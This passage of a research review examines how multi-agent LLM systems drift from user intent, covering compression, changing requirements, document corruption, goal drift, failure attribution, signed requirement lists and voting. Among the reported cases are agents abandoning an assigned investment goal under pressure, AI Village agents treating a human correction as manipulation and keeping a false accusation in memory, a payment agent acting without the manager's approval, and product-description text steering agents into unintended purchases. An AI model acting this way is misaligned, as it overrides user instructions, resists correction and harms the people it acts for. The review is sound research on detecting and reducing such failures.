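Compaction can also weaken the effect of recent information. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared what agents did next when they had a summary and when they had the full history, with 24 samples for each. It found that recent events that should have changed the agent's plan had a weaker or distorted effect once they were summarized.

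Users also change their minds, and an agent must then disregard earlier requirements it can still see. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test built from tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics problems. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements during a conversation. For example, the user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The final task is the same as in the original problem, so the researchers could compare the results with those of a model that received the whole task at once.

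All eight models did much worse after a conversation with many changes. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59.2% of the tasks when it got them in one message, but 18.4% after the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a control conversation with equally many turns but no changes, and 0.469 for conversations with changes, so length wasn't the main reason for the drop.

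Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help either. The table shows scores for conversations with a medium number of changes.

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, condensed by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation, condensed in two phases | 0.392 |
| The conversation and a model-written list of current requirements | 0.467 |
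| The conversation and a correct list of current requirements | 0.549 |

A summary can keep both the old and new requirements without making clear which applies. A separate list solves that problem, but even a correct list left scores well below 0.778. Zhang and colleagues point to an indirect effect that could explain part of this. An early instruction may already have led to a plan or a partial answer, which can keep shaping the work after the instruction is gone. In the payment example, if the manager withdrew permission to pay a vendor after an agent had counted that payment in the weekly total, deleting the permission wouldn't correct the total.

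The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the hardest conversations in the initial test averaged 37 turns and included up to five discarded alternatives for a single requirement. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that an old instruction influenced the answer, since the score counts every kind of error a model can make when reconstructing a task from a conversation.

### Documents that change with every edit

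Sometimes the shared memory is the document being edited. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens to a document after many rounds of editing. They gave a model an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting an account book into a file for each type of expense and then merging the files again in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original. Each edit is a separate session, so the model has only the current files to work from.

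The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially intact. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of about six percentage points.

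The damage grew more slowly over time. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in its first pair of edits. If it had kept losing that share of the remainder, 56% would have been left after 20 edits and only 5% after 100. It actually had 71.5% after 20, and 58.7% at the end of a longer test with 100 edits. But the scores were still falling at that point, so the researchers found no level at which the damage stopped. (They also had to reuse the same few editing tasks, so a longer series of new tasks might have done more harm.)

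About 80% of the loss came from sudden drops of at least 10 percentage points after a single pair of edits, so these averages make the decline look more gradual than it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs. A document could come through several rounds almost unchanged and then lose a large part of its content in one. Weaker models more often deleted content, while stronger ones tended to replace it with incorrect content. An incorrect entry is probably harder to notice than a missing one, and the next agent to open the file has no reason to doubt it.

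### Goals in long runs

An agent can also drift from its goal while the original wording is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Technical Report* (2025) using a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails from its colleagues then pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

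The drift score is the difference between the share of money the agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure and the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2. Agents with a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, depending on the model. Drift fell significantly when the agents were also told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions. The agents became more likely to continue patterns in their context as it grew longer, and the researchers think this partly caused the drift.

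Those models date from 2024, and later ones did far better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds of trading, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

Models that hold to a goal on their own can drift when they take over from an agent that has drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o-mini had moved away from its goal, then let it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both held to the goal on their own, but given this record, they generally drifted further from it. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the different versions of the test.

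In one version, many models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. Even GPT-5-mini, which consistently followed the goal fully with these instructions, often failed to do so when they were less explicit. A coding agent could easily drift in the same way, writing its own code correctly but leaving a predecessor's faulty design in place.

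The takeover test used only one record of a drifting agent and ten runs per model, and the effect varied a good deal in a second simulation set in a hospital emergency department. The test still shows that a model that is reliable when it starts fresh can be unreliable when it continues another agent's work.

### Evidence that drift can level off

Longer runs don't always mean more drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged over many turns of conversation in artificial rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a test based on customer service. The divergence settled at a stable level instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered that level. The paper explains this as an equilibrium, much like the balance between loss and repair in a chain of agents. Even when drift is stable, an agent can remain some distance from what the user wanted.

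The documents, by contrast, were still getting worse after 100 edits. One likely reason for the difference is access to a source, which chains of agents also seem to need for real repair. A reminder restores the goal, whatever the agent did in earlier turns, but an agent that opens a damaged account book has no intact copy to compare it with.

### The AI Village's memory

The AI Village shows what these processes can look like when agents run for months. It now has 27 agents, active for eight hours a day. According to Kozobarich, each agent must update its memory file after 40 actions and begins its next session with that file. The Village is a field site with no control group, Kozobarich chose episodes that were worth telling, and many of the agents' goals were stranger than those a company would assign.

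In one episode, the agents spent a day looking for a document that they had made up. When humans told them that it didn't exist, they took the correction for an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. They treated their logs of searching for the document and discussing it as evidence that it was real. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that describes the episode as the moment they chose to trust their collective experience over official statements, so any agent that reads that history will find the mistake presented as a principle.

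Another agent, Claude Code, had a technical failure during a game in which some players were secretly saboteurs, and the other agents voted it out. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this in their conversation but let the vote stand, and one of them noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues." Later sessions would start from that memory, which still contained the accusation.

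More records didn't solve the problem. The agents wrote onboarding guides that they never showed to newcomers and rediscovered lessons they had already written down. They can now search the Village's history but seldom make practical use of it. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave texts for later ones. Information became more stable over time when agents read, changed and combined those texts, while texts that no agent reused contributed little.

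## Measuring drift and tracing failures to their source

Detecting drift means comparing what a team of agents did or wrote with what the user asked for. Researchers have made this comparison at four places, and a check at any one of them can miss something that a check at another would catch.

| What is measured | What it shows in the payment example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final result | Fourteen correct payments | The skipped approval |
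| A message | The checker's note doesn't mention the manager | Whether the next agent acts on the changed wording |
| The whole trace | The condition weakens in the brief, then becomes an approval in the note | Decisions that no agent wrote down |
| Change over time | This Friday's run resembles last Friday's | A misreading that was there from the start |

The trace contains the most information, but reading it takes a long time. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so there may be no sign that anyone needs to read the trace. It also used several judge models to assess the final answers. Their assessments sometimes differed on what had gone wrong, even with the same inputs and definitions of failure.

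### Final results in 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues made the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams, relying mainly on final results. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The structures were a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, a mesh, and a hybrid in which workers under an orchestrator could also message each other. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025.

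The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each task and how far the best and worst team structures were above or below it, in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
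| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In absolute terms, the best result was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% and the worst was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average is a poor predictor of how a team will do on a particular task. The figures for bugs and command-line tasks are also rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 of them.

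A low score doesn't have to mean drift. In the planning task, a single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe, moving the material and making the item. A team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its fixed computation budget on messages, so it could have failed even if it understood the request perfectly. The best-supported finding in the comparison is also about tradeoffs. Adding agents helps less once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

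### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The same paper's widely quoted amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for orchestrator-led teams, cannot be ratios of team failure rates to single-agent failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

Kim and colleagues put the actual failure rate of multi-agent teams at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The average success rates they publish imply a ratio of 1.18 for teams of independent agents and 1.01, or almost no difference, for teams led by an orchestrator.

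The larger factors come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces, and the paper describes them as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. That description is hard to reconcile with the highest value, 17.2 for the independent agents, because those agents exchanged no messages and the paper gives their rate of coordination failures as 0%. The system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the 17.2 may reflect how many individual mistakes reached the combined output uncorrected. It can't be evidence that mistakes grew as agents passed them on.

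The factor also does little to predict success. In a statistical model with 19 predictors, its own effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the number of predictors tested. This was a weak test because the researchers gave each structure one value of the factor for all models and tasks, so the analysis had only five different values.

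Their breakdown of errors by type is more relevant to drift. Two of the types are context omission, in which an agent fails to use something established earlier, and coordination failure, which includes misread messages.

| Structure | Context omission | Coordination failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.1% | 0% |
| Mesh | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 8.3% | 1.8% |

Messages seem to help agents keep track of what has been established, but agents can also misread them. The hybrid structure, which had the highest coordination overhead, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%.

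### A taxonomy of failed runs

Researchers can also sort traces by what went wrong in them. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators, and it groups 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the results. They also published more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks, which they labelled using a language model.

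Agreement between the human annotators was 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by guessing, for instance, a score of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. This high score shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a label identifies the cause of a failure.

Misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports a share of 36.9% from an early version of the taxonomy, based on just over 200 traces. A later breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the share at 32.3%, divided as follows.

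| Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent strays from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent goes ahead without asking about something unclear | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

The group's name is therefore misleading, and its 32.3% is not the share of failures caused by drift. Nearly two thirds of that figure comes from two modes that can occur in an agent working alone: acting against its own reasoning and straying from its task. The two modes that clearly involve information lost between agents, ignored input and withheld information, make up less than 3% of all failures.

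The taxonomy has no separate mode for two agents that read the same instruction differently, so it would also be wrong to conclude that drift causes under 3% of failures. An annotator might say that the payment worker disobeyed the task specification (a mode in the system design group), that it failed to ask for clarification, or that the checker verified the invoices incorrectly. All three labels fit, and each belongs to a different group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this problem with a group of forecasting agents whose estimates had settled around a midpoint. The closest description was that the agents interpreted the same target differently, but the case didn't fit any single mode cleanly.

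Failure labels also appear in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the taxonomy to agents running newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but also in 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A developer who saw only the failed runs would have overestimated how much harm incorrect verification does.

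Cemri and colleagues' traces came from models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, which are now several generations old, so the proportions may well differ today. The traces also came from systems in which the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 failure modes don't arise there, including the loss of a common conversation history. Others mean something different there, because an action faithful to one person's wishes can be a failure from another's point of view.

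### A stability index and a simulated decline

A team that runs for months could also be compared with its own past. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index for this purpose and distinguishes three types of drift:

- **Semantic drift:** the output moves away from the original intent. For example, a financial agent's reports gradually dwell less on risks and more on opportunities.
- **Coordination drift:** the agents work together less well. For example, a router starts to favour some agents and leaves other specialists idle.
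- **Behavioural drift:** an agent adopts a new way of working. For example, it begins to store interim results in the chat instead of in the memory tool.

The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and the index is

ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.

R is the average for response consistency, T for tool use, C for coordination between agents, and B for behavioural limits, such as output length and how often humans have to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is then calculated over windows of 50 interactions and signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

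If coordination collapsed completely and everything else stayed perfect, the weighted index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20, or exactly 0.75. That isn't below the threshold, so the alarm wouldn't go off.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures change rather than drift away from the user's request. If the payment team had treated the checker's "approved" as the manager's consent from the first day, it could get a perfect score every week. This matters because so many constraints disappear at the first handoff, before there is a baseline to compare against. The index might also flag a team that changed its habits because the manager asked it to.

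Rath's paper, often cited for finding that drift cut the rate of successful tasks by 42%, used simulations rather than observations of working agents. The simulated rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, which is 42% in relative terms and about 37 percentage points. The 847 simulated workflows used assumed characteristics of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the simulation's parameters also determined which outputs counted as correct. The paper calls the decline "projected", but people who quote the number tend to omit that word.

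The comparison is partly circular as well. Drifting workflows, those with an index below 0.70, reportedly needed human help about three times as often as those above 0.85. But how often humans step in is one of the twelve measures in the index, so a workflow that needed more help was more likely to be classed as drifting.

Drift also accelerated in the simulation. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first hundred and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Most experiments with real models have instead found large losses early on and smaller ones later. The three types of drift may still be useful as a vocabulary, but the numbers aren't good evidence of how fast real teams deteriorate.

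### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by defining a decisive error. A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust.

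In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

An example in Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), *BLADE*, shows why the cause of a failure can be hard to see. A team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. One agent's code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The final answer was wrong because it faithfully copied the misread result. To find the error, someone has to compare what an agent received with how it interpreted it.

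In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call the steps that pass an error along "carriers" and the point where the failure becomes visible the "symptom". A long run can have many carriers, which look wrong when compared with the right answer even though each seems reasonable given the step before it.

The payment example has only four steps, and it is already difficult.

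| Step | What happened | Would correcting it have prevented the payments? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The orchestrator's brief | It didn't name the person who approves | Perhaps, if the checker had then passed this on |
| 2. The checker's note | It called the invoices "approved" | Probably, since the worker pays only approved invoices |
| 3. The payments | The worker paid all fourteen | Yes |
| 4. The worker's report | It said that the payments were complete | No, the money had already gone |

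The manager would notice the problem at step 4, if at all. Stopping the worker at step 3 would have helped, but the worker had no reason to stop. The rule of the earliest decisive error places the cause at step 1 or step 2, depending on what the checker would have written with a better brief. The trace doesn't show this, because it records only what the checker wrote after the original brief. Running the checker again with a corrected brief would give some evidence, though its wording might vary between runs.

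A failure can also become visible late because agents get stuck. They may repeat an unsuccessful search until they reach the step limit, so the run ends dozens of steps after the instruction that started the loop. Liao and colleagues' method checks for such loops separately. Without this check, the share of decisive steps it found in short runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

The definition of a decisive error works best for failures with one clear cause, and some failures have no decisive error. Suppose two orchestrators each leave out the manager's condition, and the workers under both make payments. If the other branch carries on as before, correcting one brief would stop only half of the payments, so neither error is decisive by itself. Gradual drift could have the same structure, with several small changes that each make the failure a little more likely.

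### How well models find the cause

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, consists of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Most are runs of at most ten steps by automatically generated teams. The other 58 are from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels at first and settled these by discussion, so the final labels are a matter of judgement.

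Early results were poor. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method, the best for finding the exact step, was right 14.2% of the time. GPT-4o identified the agent more accurately when given the whole trace at once, but found the step more accurately when it went through the trace one step at a time.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The table shows how often different approaches found the exact step. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *AgenTracer* (2025), and those for the three newest models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

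| Approach | Short runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' method | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The three newest models' scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. They are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues tested these models on about half of the benchmark. With 28 runs, the difference between 35.7% and 39.3% is a single run. Still, the best current approaches seem to find the exact step in about half of the short runs and somewhat more than a third of the longer ones. They are much better at naming the agent, and Opus 5 did so correctly in 82.1% of the Magentic-One runs.

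GPT-4o's improvement is striking because the model stayed the same. Liao and colleagues' method first identifies which steps used information from which others. It then traces the error backwards from the symptom and checks whether correcting each suspected step would have prevented the failure. It also includes rules for typical disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may partly reproduce the benchmark labellers' conventions. The method may also be tuned to GPT-4o, since it did worse with three newer open models.

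Guo and colleagues examined handoffs more directly in 1,228 failed runs. Their system estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information faithfully, misread it, or passed on an existing error. Knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised accuracy by 2.4–3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where the researchers tested them. On three of the four, checking only the likely connections worked at least as well as checking every possible pair of steps, with 13–23% as many checks.

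Models may also have more of the information needed to find an error than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it processed the short runs. The classifier picked the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself reached at most 14.3% when asked. The classifier may have partly learned regularities of the benchmark, such as where in a run errors tend to occur, so this doesn't prove that the model had identified the cause.

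Larger datasets avoid some of the uncertainty about labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, so the cause is known. But this also means that every failure has a single cause at a single step. A method could do very well on such runs and still be poor at recognising a request that several agents had each changed slightly. Scores can also be higher when the test data resembles a model's training data, as it did in the main test of *ASCon* (2026), a model trained to find the faulty step, which succeeded in 63.9% of cases.

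An approximate diagnosis may be enough for a developer. In the original tests on Magentic-One, when GPT-4o was given the whole trace, it found the exact step in only a few percent of runs but came within five steps in 43.1%. All three original methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall. Errors in individual cases partly cancel out in such counts, so a team can learn which agent to fix first even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any particular run.

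## Correcting drift with explicit requirements, checks and votes

Finding the faulty step after a run wouldn't bring back the vendor payments, so developers also try to correct drift while the agents are still working. They can list the user's requirements, check results against that list, or have several copies of an agent repeat a step and vote on the answer. A list helps only if its writer understood the request. Checking works only if software or a reviewer can test the requirements, and voting works only if the copies rarely make the same mistake.

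In the handoff experiments, the researchers supplied the correct blocker fields and allowlists themselves, but a working system has to get the requirements from the request.

### Turning a request into testable conditions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, built a system that does this. An orchestrator reads a business request, such as one about access rights or payment approvals, and writes a handoff for two workers. A merger agent combines their proposals into a decision. Each synthetic task has three settings to fill in and two mandatory requirements. The request also contains preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule.

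For each mandatory requirement, the orchestrator copies the exact sentence and translates it into a condition that software can evaluate, built from a few operations such as "equals", "at most", "not" and "if… then". In the payment example, an entry might look like this:

- **Quote:** "Send nothing before I approve."
- **Condition:** if payments_sent = 1, then manager_approved = 1.

Ordinary code discards any entry whose quote doesn't appear word for word in the request, which removes invented requirements. It then adds a digital signature that reveals any later change to the list. When the merger proposes a decision, the code evaluates every condition. If any condition fails, the merger gets one chance to correct the decision. If the new decision also fails, the system takes no action.

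The researchers compared this with free text and with a structured message that had a separate entry for each requirement. The table shows the results when nobody was attacking the system.

| Model and handoff | Correct decision | Decision breaking a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, structured message | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, signed list | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
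| gpt-oss-20b, structured message | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed list | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b, structured message | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b, signed list | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

With Qwen3-8B, the signed list prevented about three quarters of the violations but didn't increase the number of correct decisions. It mostly replaced bad decisions with no decision, which is better when a bad decision would mean an irreversible bank transfer.

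The other two models already did well with structured messages and did slightly worse with the signed list. Violations rose from one to four in 36 tasks with gpt-oss-20b and from three to six with gemma-4-12b. These differences are too small to establish that the list does harm, but they don't suggest a benefit either. gpt-oss-20b also failed to produce a usable list in eight of the 36 tasks.

The signature had no effect on ordinary drift. With Qwen3-8B, the same checks let through violations in 14.6% of runs whether or not the list was signed. Signing is useful against tampering because it exposes changes made to the list between agents, but it can't expose changes made to the request before the orchestrator reads it.

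### Code and models as checkers

The researchers also had a model judge the same decisions that the code checked. Of 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. The code raised 12 fewer false alarms than the model on 28 acceptable decisions. The 61 violations came from runs in which one agent received misleading text. gpt-oss-20b produced too few violations for a comparison, so this result comes from one small model.

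Code evaluates a condition without error, so the violations it missed must come from errors in the list. Qwen3-8B's lists contained 85.1% of the true requirements, but about 30% of the entries in those lists were not true requirements. Most of these extra entries were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory, and such entries can block a good decision.

As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's team a perfect list of requirements, and violations fell to zero in every condition. This was almost guaranteed, because the code was then checking the same rules used for scoring. But it shows that the remaining risk lay in the orchestrator's first reading of the request. Even with the perfect list, the team reached a correct decision in only 60.4% of runs without an attack and did nothing in the rest, so agents may still be unable to satisfy requirements when they have the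 complete list.

If the orchestrator misreads an instruction at the start, every later check can still pass. Suppose it had translated the manager's sentence as "if payments_sent = 1, then invoices_approved = 1". The quote would still be genuine, the signature would still be valid, and the condition would be satisfied as soon as the checker had approved the invoices.

### What agent protocols guarantee

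The protocols that connect agents don't solve this problem. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard for communication between agents from different developers. Each agent has a "card" that describes it. According to Chen and colleagues, the A2A specification lets developers sign this card but defines no fields for verifying that a message or result is unchanged. Developers can add encrypted connections that authenticate both sides and protect messages in transit.

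AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, uses signed payment mandates, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a payment reflects the user's intent. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which text in product descriptions led agents to make validly signed purchases that the user hadn't intended.

None of these mechanisms guarantees that the receiver understands a message as the sender or the user meant it. The checker could have sent "Fourteen vendor invoices checked and approved for Friday" over a secure connection, with a verified identity and a valid signature, and the payment worker would still have paid. Tracking the claim's origin would show that it came from the checker, but someone would still have to know that the manager's approval was what mattered.

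### The arithmetic of voting

Voting addresses a different problem, random error. If an agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, its chance of completing a task that needs 1,000 correct steps in a row is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose three copies do each step separately and the majority decides. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

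The chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%.

This assumes that the copies' errors are independent. If all copies share a fifth of their errors, all three make the same mistake in 0.2% of steps, and the vote can't catch it. The remaining random errors raise the vote's error rate to about 0.22% of steps, and the chance of success is only about 11%.

| Copies per step | Success with independent errors | Success if copies share a fifth of their errors |
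|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 11% |
| 5 | 99% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the voters' shared features make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If this never happens, a large enough group still gets the right answer, though it needs more voters than an independent group would.

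### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already cheap.

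A separate agent handled each move. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The researchers used a lead of three, which was enough because the model's usual error rate was closer to 0.1%.

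The task suits voting unusually well. Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so no agent had to work out what the user wanted. Each agent also received the exact position of every disk instead of a summary, so almost no information could be lost at a handoff. Each step had one correct move, so software could easily compare the answers.

Errors were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors further by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

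They describe the experiment as a test of execution, not of the insight needed to find a strategy. If the prompt had given the wrong strategy, the agents would presumably have followed it and voted for the wrong moves.

### How often models make the same mistake

Errors are much less independent in tasks that require judgement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human readers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a correlation φ (phi) among n voters into an equivalent number of independent votes:

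n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong in 9.1% of cases. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

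People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable minority readings. But this disagreement makes the result more relevant to drift, because it suggests models from different companies tend to choose the same reading where people differ.

Other tests found the same problem:

- **Law:** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
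- **Trading:** *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models it tested, which made their three votes worth about 1.03.
- **Mathematics:** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. This was about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

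On the mathematics test, no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Mistakes in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong on a question, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated than those of weaker models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer roughly 60% of the time.

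Agents also make similar choices when there is no right answer. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same branch name, Anthropic describes a writing workshop in which several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in another swarm had to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures. Agents that make such similar choices may well interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way too.

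### When every copy misreads the request

A majority vote makes the more likely interpretation even more likely to prevail, even if it is wrong. If each copy of the payment worker has a 60% chance of taking "approved" to mean that the manager has consented, a majority will choose this reading 65% of the time with three copies and 98% of the time with 101. If every copy misreads the word, voting won't correct the error.

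Checks fail in the same way if they rely on the same misreading. A second model may notice the ambiguity, but only if it reads the sentence differently from the first. Adding more copies of the model doesn't add information about what the manager meant, because they all read the same words, so the most direct remedy is to ask her.

Anthropic points out that a model should sometimes stop to resolve an ambiguity. Even "buy me new shoes" leaves the size and budget unstated. Chen and colleagues propose showing the user each mandatory requirement that would authorise an irreversible or external action, along with the sentence it came from, and asking for confirmation before signing the list of requirements.

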